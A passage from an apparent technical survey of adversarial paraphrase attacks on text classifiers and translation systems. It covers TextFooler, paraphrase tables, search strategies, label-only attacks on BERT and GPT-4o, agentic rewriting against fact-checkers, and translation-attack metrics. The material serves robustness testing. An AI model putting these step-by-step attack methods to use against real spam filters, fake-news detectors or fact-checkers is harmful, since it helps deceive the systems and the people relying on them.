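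Another solution is to train the vectors on paraphrases. Wieting, Bansal and colleagues (2015), in *From Paraphrase Database to Compositional Paraphrase Model and Back*, did this with 112,894 pairs of words to make embeddings called Paragram. For each pair x₁ and x₂, training reduces

max(0, 1 − x₁·x₂ + x₁·t₁) + max(0, 1 − x₁·x₂ + x₂·t₂)

Here t₁ and t₂ are the words most similar to x₁ and x₂ among the other pairs in the same small batch of training data. The total is zero only when x₁ and x₂ are more similar to each other than x₁ is to t₁ and x₂ is to t₂, by at least 1. If "expensive" and "costly" are a pair and "cheap" is in the same batch, "cheap" is likely to be t₁ or t₂, so training pushes it away from them. With 25 numbers per word, this training raised the correlation on SimLex-999 from 0.21 to 0.56. Ordinary embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word reached 0.38.

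A later version of Paragram scored 0.69, and counter-fitting raised that to 0.74. For comparison, individual raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.78 with the final human ratings. After counter-fitting, the vectors for "bride" and "groom" were still far too similar, as were those for "breakfast" and "dinner", so an attack that uses these vectors needs further checks.

### TextFooler step by step

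Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, built TextFooler on the counter-fitted Paragram vectors. It is a black-box attack, but the classifier must return confidence scores. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word of the text in turn and record how the classifier's confidence changes.
2. Rank the words by the size of this effect, leaving out function words such as "the" and "when".
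3. For the highest-ranked word, fetch up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.
4. Discard neighbours that are a different part of speech from the original.
5. Put each remaining neighbour into the text, and discard it if the Universal Sentence Encoder gives the new text too low a similarity score.
6. If any replacement changes the label, stop and return the one that keeps the text most similar to the original. Otherwise, make the replacement that lowers confidence in the correct label the most, and repeat from step 3 with the next word.

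In step 1, a word's score is normally the drop in the classifier's confidence in the correct label when the word is deleted. If deleting "riveting" lowers the confidence that a review is positive from 0.90 to 0.55, the word scores 0.35. If the deletion changes the label, the score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. For example, if confidence in "positive" falls from 0.90 to 0.30 and confidence in "negative" rises from 0.10 to 0.70, the word scores 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20.

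The attack depends on this ranking. Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on BERT, a language model they had further trained to classify film reviews. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%. When they replaced the same proportion of words but chose them at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%.

### What the filters miss

Each filter removes a different kind of bad replacement, but some bad replacements pass every filter. The examples below come from Jin and colleagues, Morris and colleagues, and the neighbour lists above.

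| Filter | What it removes | Bad replacement that still passed |
|---|---|---|
| Word similarity | Words with distant vectors, such as "grey" for "dull" | "motorbike" for "ride", in a review calling a film a "romantic ride" |
| Part of speech | Words from another class, such as "afford" for "expensive" | "motorcycle" for "biking", in "A man with headphones is biking" |
| Sentence similarity | Words that don't fit the text, such as "diction" for "expressive" | "Gargantuan" for "Great", in "Great character interaction" |

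"Motorbike" was accepted as a substitute because an embedding has only one vector for each word, whatever the word means in a particular sentence. The same problem caused "testify" to replace "shows" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other."

The task can also affect whether a replacement is acceptable. Changing "kid" to "girl" would rarely affect whether a film review is positive. But Jin and colleagues also attacked systems that judge whether one sentence follows from another. "A kid is running" follows from "a kid with red hat is running", but "a girl is running" does not, so a system should change its answer after this replacement.

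TextFooler's published code also differs from the paper. According to TextAttack, an open-source toolkit that reimplements 24 published attacks, the code sets the cut-off for word similarity at 0.5 instead of the paper's 0.7 and lets nouns replace verbs. TextAttack's implementation checks sentence similarity over a window of only 15 words and skips the check for shorter texts. It also compares each altered text with the previous one instead of the original, so several small changes in meaning can add up.

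A mistake in the code makes the attack stricter. When comparing sentence vectors, the code leaves out a division by π, so it accepts only vectors up to about 29° apart. With the division, the same cut-off would have allowed up to 90°.

Jin and colleagues found that removing the sentence check made almost no difference on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs where the average text has 8 words. They suggested that the encoder is less sensitive to changes in short texts, but the check may have skipped most of these texts because they were too short. Anyone who reports a TextFooler result should therefore say which version and settings they used.

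TextFooler does not check grammar, apart from comparing parts of speech. When Morris and colleagues ran its output through LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, half of the altered texts had more errors than the originals. One contained the phrase "we can appreciative it anyway". They therefore added LanguageTool as a filter in their stricter version of the attack, and also raised the similarity cut-offs to 0.9 for words and 0.98 for sentences.

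They then removed one filter at a time to see which had the greatest effect. On film reviews, the strict attack succeeded 10.6% of the time with all filters in place, 11.6% without the grammar check, 28.7% without the sentence check, and 52.9% without the word cut-off. The filters ranked in the same order on four other datasets.

A tester who gets too many bad replacements should first try raising the word-similarity cut-off. But this filter compares the two words without their context, so a higher cut-off will also reject some replacements that fit the sentence. For example, "picture" can replace "film" in a movie review, but not in most other texts.

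These filters all depend on language resources that exist for English but not for every language. Lent (2025), in *Beyond Weaponization*, had to drop the stop-word list, part-of-speech check and sentence check to extend TextFooler to 70 languages.

### Replacements from a paraphrase table

The Paraphrase Database, which Ganitkevitch and colleagues released in 2013, avoids most antonyms because it matches phrases by their translations instead of their contexts. They started with over 100 million sentences in both English and another language, and recorded two English phrases as paraphrases if they matched the same foreign phrase. For example, "thrown into jail" and "imprisoned" both matched the German "festgenommen". The researchers estimated the probability of each paraphrase as in back-translation, but with phrases instead of sentences.

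"Cheap" and "expensive" appear in similar contexts but rarely have the same translation, so a method that matches phrases by shared translations seldom pairs them. An older method that compared contexts matched "thrown into prison" with "began the trial of" and "ordered the execution of".

Excluding entries that pair a phrase with itself, the English database has 7.6 million pairs of single words, 68.4 million pairs of longer phrases, and 93.6 million pairs of patterns, such as "the X of the Y" and "the Y's X".

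The entries vary in quality. Wieting and colleagues had crowd workers rate 3,000 phrase pairs from 1 (dissimilar or contradictory) to 5 (equivalent in many contexts). About 37% averaged at least 4, and 28% averaged below 3. One bad pair was "can not adopt" and "is able to accept". The sample left out pairs that shared most of their words, so the database as a whole may be better. But the database's confidence scores correlated only weakly (0.25) with the human ratings.

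A later release added labels for the relation between phrases and a new score that estimates whether people would accept each pair. Merkhofer and colleagues used this release to generate the paraphrases for their attacks on translation systems. They compiled 2.3 million entries labelled as equivalent into a finite-state transducer.

A finite-state transducer is a network of points joined by arrows. Each arrow reads at most one word, writes at most one word, and has a weight (lower is better). Given a sentence, a program follows every path that reads all of its words in order. The words written along each path form a rewording, and the path's weight is the sum of its arrows' weights. Merkhofer and colleagues based the weights on the logarithms of the acceptance scores.

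The program stores all the possible rewordings in a lattice, a network in which they share any common parts. If ten words in a sentence have two alternatives each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible versions, but a lattice needs only 30 arrows to represent those ten positions. The program removes duplicate paths and then finds the lowest-weight ones without writing out the rest.

Merkhofer and colleagues kept the best 1,000 versions of each sentence. Generating them took an average of 0.085 seconds on one processor, without a GPU. For the black-box attacks described earlier, they then had to translate all the candidates, which is much slower.

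The transducer does not check whether a phrase fits its new surroundings. One candidate changed "detonated a recently detected mine" to "detonated most recently detected mine", losing the article. Another changed "Thursday" to "Today (thursday)". The meaning is still clear in both cases, but a translation error caused by the first may be partly due to the broken grammar.

### Choosing phrase replacements with a language model

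A paraphrase table can only replace phrases it contains. In *Phrase-level Adversarial Example Generation for Neural Machine Translation*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2022) instead use BERT to generate replacement phrases. Their main example is "A cooked hot dog in a bun with ketchup and relish." Replacing one word at a time might produce "warm dog", because "warm" is a reasonable substitute for "hot" in most sentences. Their method, PAEG, replaces the whole phrase with "sausage rolls".

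PAEG is a white-box attack that uses the translation system's gradient to find the words whose vectors most affect the error. If a word belongs to a phrase, PAEG hides each word of the phrase in turn and uses BERT to predict the ten most likely words for that position. It then forms every combination, giving 100 candidates for a two-word phrase and 10,000 for a four-word phrase. Most of these are nonsense, so it keeps only those that appear in a dictionary of phrases extracted from real text. In the largest vocabulary the paper describes, the English dictionary has 0.9 million phrases.

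To choose among the remaining candidates, PAEG averages the word vectors in each phrase. It then picks the candidate c that maximises

cos(e(c) − e(x), g(c))

where e(x) and e(c) are the average vectors of the original phrase and the candidate, and g(c) is the average gradient. In other words, it chooses the phrase that moves the vector most directly towards a larger error.

BERT suggests words that fit the sentence but may change its meaning. For example, "He likes drawing apples" can become "He likes eating apples". Wan and colleagues could accept this because they were making training data and changed the target-side words to match. An attacker would also need to check that the meaning stays the same. Even the hot dog example is imperfect, since a sausage roll is a different food and "A cooked sausage rolls" is ungrammatical.

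Replacing phrases produced better training data than replacing single words. In Chinese-to-English translation, switching to single words lowered the system's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations, from 43.24 to 41.96. This result does not show that phrase replacement would make a stronger attack.

### What each kind of paraphrase can change

Lei and colleagues illustrate word replacement with the sentence "I like to eat lunch in this cafe." Their lists offer three alternatives each for "like" and "cafe", and two each for "eat", "lunch", "in" and "this". Counting the original words, that gives 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 versions, including "I love to have brunch in this eatery". Each substitute is a single word in the same position as the original, so a tester can easily find the cause of an error by restoring the original words one at a time. But small changes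 in meaning, such as from "lunch" to "brunch", can add up.

Word replacement also misses some simple errors. TextFooler never changes "what" or "which", because both are on its list of function words, so it could not have found Ribeiro and colleagues' rule "What NOUN → Which NOUN". The list also includes "not" and "never", which is useful because changing them would usually reverse the meaning, but it doesn't include "hardly" or "barely".

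A phrase table can replace idioms and change the number of words, for example by turning "thrown into jail" into "imprisoned". PAEG can't make that change because it replaces each word in the original phrase with one new word. Some patterns in the Paraphrase Database also reorder nearby words. But neither method can reorganise a whole sentence into something like "This cafe is where I like to have lunch".

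Sentence paraphrasers, especially those that control grammatical structure, can change how a sentence is built, but they are more likely to lose details than word and phrase substitution. In the fake-news story that Lei and colleagues altered, the suspect "tried to get into a house through the back door". Sentence-level paraphrasing changed this to "get in the home" and omitted the back door. Their attack rewords both whole sentences and single words, so a tester who uses it should check for lost details as well as word-substitution errors.

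## Searching the paraphrase set for an error

An attacker with 50 back-translations of a sentence can try them all, but word replacement usually gives far too many versions for that. If a sentence has 20 words, each word has 15 possible replacements, and the attacker may change at most four words, there are about 249 million versions. Of these, 42,750 have exactly two changes, because there are 190 ways to choose the two positions and 15² ways to fill them.

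| Words changed | Calculation | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 20 × 15 | 300 |
| 2 | 190 × 15² | 42,750 |
| 3 | 1,140 × 15³ | 3,847,500 |
| 4 | 4,845 × 15⁴ | 245,278,125 |
| Total | | 249,168,676 |

Testing every version at 100 queries per second would take about 29 days. Without a limit on the number of changes, there would be 16²⁰ (about 10²⁴) versions.

Greedy search avoids most of this work. It tries every single replacement and keeps the one that most increases the probability of a wrong answer. It then looks for the best second change to the new sentence, and so on. With four changes, it needs at most

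20 × 15 + 19 × 15 + 18 × 15 + 17 × 15 = 1,110 queries

which would take about 11 seconds.

### When greedy search comes close to the best attack

Lei and colleagues state the attacker's problem as

l* = argmax C_y(V(T_l(x))), subject to ‖l‖₀ ≤ m

Here x is the original text and y is the wrong label the attacker wants. The list l has one number per word. A 0 keeps the word, and any other number selects one of its replacements. T_l(x) is the resulting text, V converts it to vectors, and C_y is the classifier's output for label y. ‖l‖₀ counts the nonzero entries, so requiring ‖l‖₀ ≤ m limits the attacker to changing at most m words. For "I like to eat lunch in this cafe", the list [0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 0, 0, 3] gives "I love to have brunch in this eatery".

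This problem is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a fast method that always finds the best answer. But greedy search is guaranteed to do fairly well if the gains from successive changes diminish. Let f(S) be the highest output for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only words in the set of positions S. The function f is submodular if, whenever X is part of a larger set Y and position s is in neither,

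f(X ∪ {s}) − f(X) ≥ f(Y ∪ {s}) − f(Y)

In other words, permission to change one more word never helps more after other changes than it did before them. Here are some invented probabilities that a classifier labels "The acting was dull and the plot was slow" as positive:

| Words the attacker may change | Highest probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| "dull" | 0.30 |
| "slow" | 0.25 |
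| Both | 0.40 |

Changing "slow" adds 0.15 on its own but only 0.10 once the attacker can also change "dull".

If f is submodular, greedy search achieves at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible increase, the same guarantee that Ribeiro and colleagues relied on when choosing their rules. Because gains diminish, at each step at least one change in the best set of m changes would close at least 1/m of the remaining gap between the greedy result and the result of that set. Greedy search picks a change at least as good, so after m steps at most (1 − 1/m)^m of the original gap is left, which is less than 1/e.

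The guarantee covers how much the probability of the wrong label rises, not whether the label changes. With four changes, greedy search achieves at least 68% of the largest possible increase. If the best four changes would raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.60, greedy search might reach only 0.44, and a classifier with two labels would still give the right answer. The guarantee also assumes that the search finds the best combination of replacements for each set of positions. The 1,110-query version never revisits a replacement, so it could fall below 68%.

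Lei and colleagues proved that f is submodular for only two narrow types of network:

- A convolutional network, which scores short groups of neighbouring words. The groups must not overlap, the final weights must not be negative, and no replacement may lower any of the scores. The network must also lack two standard components, dropout and the softmax layer that turns scores into probabilities.
- A recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and updates a memory. The memory must be a single number, the weights must be positive, and the function that updates the memory must be non-decreasing and concave, so that it never rises faster as its input grows.

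The recurrent network they attacked had 512 memory units, so the proof does not cover it.

f is almost never submodular in practice. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack*, tested 300 texts on three classifiers and found only one text for which it was. In one film review, substituting "get" for another word raised BERT's probability of "negative" by 2.9 millionths. After a different word had been replaced with "cinema", the same substitution raised it by 4.8 millionths. One such exception is enough for a text to fail the test, so greedy search can still work well on many of the texts that failed.

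### Two changes that work only together

Greedy search can fail badly when neither of two changes helps much alone. Imagine a spam filter that reacts to either "free" or "prize", and an attacker who may change two words of "Claim your free prize today". These are invented probabilities that the filter lets the message through:

| Change | Probability of "not spam" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.10 |
| "today" → "now" | 0.15 |
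| "Claim" → "Collect" | 0.12 |
| "free" → "complimentary" | 0.11 |
| "prize" → "reward" | 0.10 |
| "now" and "Collect" | 0.17 |
| "complimentary" and "reward" | 0.90 |

Suppose every other pair gives less than 0.17. Greedy search replaces "now", then "Collect", and stops at 0.17. It never tries the pair that works, because replacing "free" alone gives less than replacing "now".

Beam search reduces this risk by keeping several partial attacks at once. A beam of three would keep "now", "Collect" and "complimentary" after the first step and find the successful pair at the second. It also needs more queries, up to 6,780 for a beam of eight in the 20-word example.

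Liu and colleagues instead use a search that can add a replacement, undo one, or exchange one for another at each step. This helps when a later change makes an earlier one unnecessary or harmful, but it would not solve the spam example, because no single exchange improves on 0.17. When they put this search into TextFooler, its success rate against BERT on film reviews rose from 78.6% to 92.9%, and the average number of queries rose from 128 to 614.

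They also tested it on an English-to-French translation system, using an existing attack that changes only the grammatical forms of words. An attack counted as successful only if it reduced the translation's BLEU score to zero. The success rate rose from 38.3% to 42.2%, and the number of queries rose from 55 to 90. Few outsiders could run this attack, because calculating BLEU requires a reference translation.

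### Rewording sentences first, then words

The attack by Lei and colleagues searches sentence paraphrases and word replacements in turn:

1. Split the document into sentences and generate up to 15 paraphrases of each, using a model from the ParaNMT-50M project.
2. Discard paraphrases that score below 0.75 for similarity to the original, where 1 means identical. The score is based on Word Mover's Distance, the smallest total distance that the word vectors of one sentence must travel to match those of the other.
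3. Use greedy search to choose paraphrases, based on the classifier's output. Stop when the probability of the wrong label reaches 0.7 or the attack has reworded 20% of the sentences (60% for emails).
4. If the probability is still below 0.7, find up to 15 embedding neighbours for each word. Discard those that score below 0.75 for similarity or that make the text much more or less probable according to a language model.
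5. Calculate the gradient for each word's vector and select the five words with the largest gradients.
6. Try all combinations of replacements for those five words and keep the best. Repeat from step 5 until the probability reaches 0.7 or the attack has changed 20% of the words.

The fluency limit in step 4 allows the text's probability to change by a factor of at most about 7.4 (a change of 2 in its natural logarithm). Lei and colleagues dropped this limit for emails because so many words were corrupted that the language model was not useful.

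The size of a word's gradient measures how sensitive the output is to that word, but not which replacement will work, so step 6 tests the actual replacements. Testing five words together also lets the attack find pairs like "complimentary" and "reward". If each of the five words had 15 replacements, there would be 16⁵, or 1,048,576, combinations per round, so the attack is practical only if the filters leave far fewer.

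The attack uses gradients only for words because a sentence paraphrase can change the number of words, and a gradient calculated beforehand might then refer to the wrong positions. Step 5 needs the gradient, so the full attack is white-box.

Lei and colleagues tested it on news articles labelled real or fake, emails labelled spam or not spam, and Yelp reviews with one star or five. They attacked a convolutional network and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network. For comparison, they reimplemented an earlier greedy attack by Kuleshov and colleagues, using the same word lists. That attack replaced only words but could change up to 50% of them.

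| Texts and network | Accuracy before | After joint attack | After earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, convolutional | 93.1% | 35.4% | 70.5% |
| News, LSTM | 93.3% | 16.5% | 22.8% |
| Emails, convolutional | 99.1% | 48.6% | 63.5% |
| Emails, LSTM | 99.7% | 31.1% | 37.6% |
| Yelp, convolutional | 93.6% | 23.1% | 41.2% |
| Yelp, LSTM | 96.4% | 30.0% | 29.2% |

In the raw results, the joint attack did more damage in every case except the LSTM on Yelp, where the earlier attack did slightly more. The results are weak evidence of how vulnerable a current system would be, because both networks are old and small. The LSTM has a single layer, and the convolutional network has one convolutional layer.

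Sentence paraphrases helped most when the attack could change few words. On Yelp reviews, changing up to 10% of the words fooled the LSTM about 5% of the time. When the attack first reworded up to 60% of the sentences, the success rate rose to almost 60%. Part of the gain must come from changing much more of the text.

Lei and colleagues also compared three ways of choosing word replacements, without sentence paraphrases. The plain gradient method estimates the effect of each replacement from the gradient and adds up the estimates, so it ignores interactions between words. These are the success rates against the convolutional network with up to 20% of words changed:

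| Texts | Plain gradient | Greedy, one word at a time | Gradient, then five words together |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 12.8% | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails | 3.4% | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp | 9.1% | 45.0% | 55.9% |

The five-word method took about a quarter as long as greedy search, but its advantage may be smaller on other systems. This network used dropout even when classifying, randomly ignoring 5% of its units, so its output varied from run to run. Lei and colleagues suggest that this noise could hide the effect of changing one word more easily than the effect of changing five.

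### Better search or looser limits?

A new attack often introduces a new search method and a new set of permitted replacements together, so it is hard to tell which one raised the success rate. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) isolated the effect of the search method by running different searches over the same replacements. The table shows results against BERT when the replacements are neighbours in counter-fitted word vectors and must meet strict similarity cut-offs of 0.9. Query counts are averages over successful attacks.

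| Search method | Yelp success | Yelp queries | Film review success | Film review queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in random order | 29.9% | 61 | 17.6% | 12 |
| Words ranked by deletion | 33.7% | 189 | 17.0% | 29 |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 810 | 20.6% | 35 |
| Beam of eight | 42.7% | 5,546 | 21.8% | 175 |
| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% | 5,098 | 21.8% | 516 |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 20,279 | 21.8% | 2,413 |

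TextFooler ranks words by deleting each one in turn. In the 20-word example, this takes 20 queries, and each of the four replacements takes up to 15 more, for a maximum of 80. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts and combines the most successful ones. A particle swarm also keeps a population, but moves each text towards the best versions found so far.

For short texts, a beam search finds nearly all the available successes with a modest number of queries. For long texts, ranking the words first takes far fewer queries, because the number grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than with its square, as it does for greedy and beam search.

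The choice of replacements affected the success rate far more than the search method did. When Yoo and colleagues took replacements from HowNet, a dictionary that breaks meanings into basic units, the success rate of deletion ranking on Yelp rose from 33.7% to 91.9%. The HowNet version set no minimum for word similarity, so many of the additional successes may be bad paraphrases. A report of an attack should therefore give the permitted replacements and the number of queries as well as the success rate.

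### When the system returns only a label

All these searches need a score that shows whether a change has helped. If the target returns only a label, almost every first change leaves the label the same, so the attacker can't tell which changes are useful. The attacker may also be limited to a few queries, since providers charge for them and may notice thousands of similar texts. In the extreme case, *Q-FAKER* (2025) assumes no access to the target's output, so the attacker creates one altered sentence and gets one attempt.

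Many label-only attacks start by replacing words at random until the label changes, then try to make the text more like the original without losing the error. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) point out in *LBA* that the usual greedy method for this second step fixes one position at a time and never returns to it. Their method instead repeatedly picks a random position from those changed in the first step and proposes another synonym there. Before querying the target, it scores the proposal for similarity, fluency and how often changes at that position have fooled the target. Better proposals are more likely to be sent to the target, but weaker ones sometimes are too, which helps the search escape from a poor early choice.

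With 50 queries per film review, LBA fooled BERT on 90.7% of texts. Four other label-only attacks had the same success rate because they used the same random starting method, but LBA changed only 14.0% of the words, compared with 21.6% for the next best. TextFooler succeeded on 13.7% of texts with 50 queries, although it had access to confidence scores. It uses many of its queries to rank the words and checks replacements more strictly.

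LBA also fooled a GPT-4o model on 71.7% of film reviews with 50 queries, but it had to change about 20% of the words, which can alter a review's meaning. To fool BERT, LBA altered reviews using 100 queries each. When ten volunteers labelled 50 of these altered reviews, they gave the original label only 70.4% of the time, compared with 90.6% for longer reviews from IMDb. Guo and colleagues do not report how often people agreed with the labels of the unaltered reviews, so some of the disagreement may not be due to the attack.

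### PivotAttack

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the original text instead. Its "pivot set" is a small group of words in the input that, if left unchanged, usually keep the label the same even when other words change. Despite the name, the method does not use a pivot language.

To find the pivot words, the attack repeatedly replaces random words with a placeholder and checks whether the label changes. If the label almost never changes, the attack abandons that text to save queries. Otherwise, it builds the pivot set one word at a time, adding the word that best preserves the label when other words are hidden. In "shaping one great character interaction throughline", it first picks "great" and then "character". It then replaces the pivot words with embedding neighbours, followed by other words if any queries remain.

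Testing every candidate word equally would use too many queries. PivotAttack uses a multi-armed bandit algorithm, which gives more tests to the candidates that are hardest to rank. The settings make the algorithm's statistical guarantee almost meaningless, since the chosen set only has to be within 0.9 of the best available set, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 15%. The evidence for the method is therefore experimental. When Liang and colleagues chose the pivot words at random, success against an LSTM on film reviews fell from 50.6% to 46.0%, so finding the right words helped only slightly.

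PivotAttack was tested on two small language models with 100 queries per text. One version of Qwen2.5 had extra training on each task, and the other models were given only a prompt.

| Model and texts | Accuracy before | PivotAttack success | Next-best attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B, film reviews | 71.5% | 62.2% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, film reviews | 79.7% | 44.1% | 43.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B with training, film reviews | 97.0% | 32.1% | 30.0% |
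| Gemma 3 1B, Yelp | 81.7% | 39.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, Yelp | 89.0% | 16.1% | 14.1% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B with training, Yelp | 98.3% | 3.9% | 3.7% |

PivotAttack was only slightly better than the next-best attack. Training Qwen2.5 on the task made much more difference to its vulnerability than the choice of attack did. The highest success rate in the paper, 93.5%, was against Qwen2.5 without this training, when it sorted Yahoo questions into ten topics. But the model's accuracy on this task was only 23.7% before the attack, so its few correct answers were probably easy to change.

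These are also raw success rates, and this attack carries a particular risk of changing a sentence's meaning. It targets the words that most affect the label, which are often the words that matter most to a reader. In "It's hard to resist his enthusiasm", it picks "hard" and "resist". Liang and colleagues say that changing these words destroys the positive sentiment, in which case a new label could be correct.

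### Combining attacks and rewriting whole sentences

Different attacks succeed on different texts, so a tester can find more errors by running several. In *OASIS*, Chen, Xiao and Liang (2026) choose a sequence of three from seven label-only attacks, which gives 7 × 6 × 5 = 210 possible sequences. They search for a good sequence on one system, using 100 film reviews, and reuse it on others. If one attack fails, the next starts again from the original text, and all three share one query budget. In their tests, a sequence chosen this way beat the individual attacks. When combined attacks don't share a budget, a fair comparison needs to count their total queries, because the extra attempts alone will make the combination look better.

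A language model can search with even fewer queries because it proposes whole rewrites that are already plausible. *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) attacked fact-checking systems that look up evidence for a political claim and return only "true" or "false". GPT-4o rewrote the claim, and if the attempt failed, a second copy of GPT-4o revised the instructions for the next one. Each claim allowed at most ten attempts.

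| Fact-checking system | Success without revising instructions | Success with revision |
|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 35.9% | 40.3% |
| ICL | 20.1% | 30.4% |
| Perplexity | 14.6% | 20.0% |

Four word- and character-level attacks, including TextFooler, had success rates of at most 3.9% on these systems. The comparison favours the rewriting attack, because the others needed confidence scores and so had to be developed on a substitute system. Rewriting cost about $0.30 to $0.50 per claim, and most successes came within the first four attempts.

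The valid success rate is probably lower. Bethany and colleagues used two similarity scores and GPT-4o, but no human reviewers, to check whether the rewrites kept the original meaning. Successful rewrites often contained hedges such as "might" and "reportedly". Adding "reportedly" to a false claim can make it true, since someone may well have reported it. A fact-checker that then answers "true" is correct.

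## Measuring attacks on machine translation

All the searches described so far need a way to recognise a successful attack. With a classifier, the tester only has to compare two labels, but a translation can change and still be right.

Scoring the translation of an altered sentence against a human translation of the original can make a correct output look wrong. *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) gives a Chinese example. The original sentence credited new technologies with the development of Asia, Europe and America. After three word replacements, it credited "the high-level leadership" with their growth. The system translated the altered sentence correctly, but its score against the old human translation fell from 39.2 to 2.9 out of 100, making the attack appear very successful.

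Scoring against the old reference can also miss a wrong translation. In October 2020, someone reported that replacing "win" with "lost" in an English sentence about an election did not change Google Translate's Chinese output. The score would not have changed either, although the translation now meant the opposite of the source.

### BLEU and chrF

The usual scores compare a system's output with a reference translation. BLEU counts the runs of one, two, three and four words in the output that also occur in the reference:

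BLEU = B · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the output's n-word runs that match, and B is a penalty for outputs shorter than the reference.

Suppose the reference is "The committee approved the plan on Monday" and the system writes "On Monday the committee passed the plan". Six of its seven words match, and so do three of its six two-word runs. None of its three-word runs match, so p₃ is 0 and so is BLEU, although the translation is perfectly good. (Many programs replace the zeros with small numbers, which makes the score low instead.)

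chrF counts runs of characters, so it gives partial credit for related words. It combines precision P, the share of the output's runs that occur in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's runs that occur in the output:

chrF = 5PR / (4P + R)

This version gives recall more weight than precision. If only single letters counted, "approve" would score 0.90 against "approved", because precision is 1 and recall is 7/8. BLEU would count the two words as a complete mismatch.

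Michel and colleagues checked both scores against human ratings of attacked sentences. The raters used a scale from 0 (completely different or meaningless) to 5 (the same meaning, in well-formed language). They judged 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences, and 1,200 pairs of English reference translations and system outputs. The study also included METEOR, which recognises synonyms and different forms of a word.

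| Correlation with human ratings | BLEU | METEOR | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| French source sentences | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| English translations | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

chrF did best, but a correlation of 0.5 or 0.6 leaves room for many wrong verdicts on single sentences.

Newer metrics such as COMET are models trained on human ratings of translations. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) tested COMET on Indian languages and found that paraphrases and synonyms hardly affected its scores, which is desirable because a reworded translation can still be correct. But negating a verb lowered the score sharply only in Tamil and Telugu, so in the other languages COMET could miss an attack that made the translation system drop a "not".

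### Weighing the damage against the change

Michel and colleagues deal with changed sources by subtracting the meaning lost in the source from the quality lost in the translation. Let x be the original sentence, x′ the rewording, y the reference translation, and t and t′ the system's translations of x and x′. With s as a similarity score from 0 to 1, usually chrF, the two losses are

source loss = 1 − s(x, x′)

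translation loss = (s(y, t) − s(y, t′)) / s(y, t)

and the attack's success is

S = 1 + translation loss − source loss

An attack succeeds if S is greater than 1. A faithful translation of x′ should move away from the reference about as far as x′ moved away from x, so the two losses cancel out and S is about 1. A higher value means that the translation got worse by more than the change in the source can explain.

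One of the candidates that Merkhofer and colleagues drew from their paraphrase table changed "Prince Harry detonated a recently detected mine in Angola" to "Prince Harry detonated most recently detected mine in Angola". The source similarity was 0.91, so the source loss was 0.09. Facebook's English-to-German system then left out the mine, producing a sentence that means "Prince Harry last detonated in Angola". The translation loss was 0.32, so

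S = 1 + 0.32 − 0.09 = 1.23

and the attack succeeded. In a more extreme case, the only change to a long sentence about criticism of The Times was a stray "'s" before the word "saying". Another German system reduced the whole sentence to "The Times is an American actress". With a source similarity of 0.99 and a translation loss of 0.89, S was 1.88.

Michel and colleagues give an example of a failed attack that scrambles letters in "C'était en Juillet 1969" to produce "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". The source similarity was only 0.54. The translation changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", but its chrF score did not fall, so S was 0.54. The scrambling was too heavy for a fair attack, but the measured translation loss of zero is also wrong, because the system dropped the month. The reference was "This is from July, 1969", so the damaged output probably gained as much from matching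 "This is" as it lost from omitting "July".

The criterion can also change which attack looks strongest. Michel and colleagues attacked a French-to-English system by changing three words per sentence in three ways. These are the averages, with S calculated from the other two columns:

| Permitted replacements | Source similarity | Translation loss | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.98 |
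| One of ten embedding neighbours | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 0.88 | 0.18 | 1.06 |

Unrestricted replacement did the most damage to the translation but changed the source even more. Only swapping letters damaged the translation more than it changed the source. chrF scores are higher for this kind of change because most of the characters survive. When Michel and colleagues used METEOR instead to measure how much of the source's meaning survived, replacing words with their embedding neighbours preserved more of it than swapping letters did in German and Czech.

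S can exceed 1 even when both translations are correct. Changing "The car is parked" to "The vehicle is parked" replaces one English word, but the correct French changes from "La voiture est garée" to "Le véhicule est garé", and three of the four words differ. S is therefore more useful as an average over many sentences, or for finding cases that a bilingual reader should check, than for judging a single translation.

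### Eight translators and 1,418 sentences

Merkhofer and colleagues used this criterion for the most careful test of paraphrase attacks on translators described here. They tested eight publicly available systems on 1,418 English news segments. Four of the systems translate into German, two into Czech and two into Chinese. Their one change to the formula was to let the loss go below zero when a translation improves, which Michel and colleagues count as a loss of zero. An attacker without a reference can't tell when a rewording has helped the system, so these accidental improvements should lower the attack's average loss.

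For each segment, the attack translated up to 1,000 candidates from the paraphrase table and chose the one that best combined a similar source with a different translation. Merkhofer and colleagues tested one attacker who had a human reference and looked for the output furthest from it, and another who had only the system's own translation of the original sentence and used that instead. They scored the results of both attacks against the human reference.

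They also had to make the scores comparable between languages. The same difference in meaning can produce very different chrF scores. Here are two pairs of news sentences, each pair scored in all four languages:

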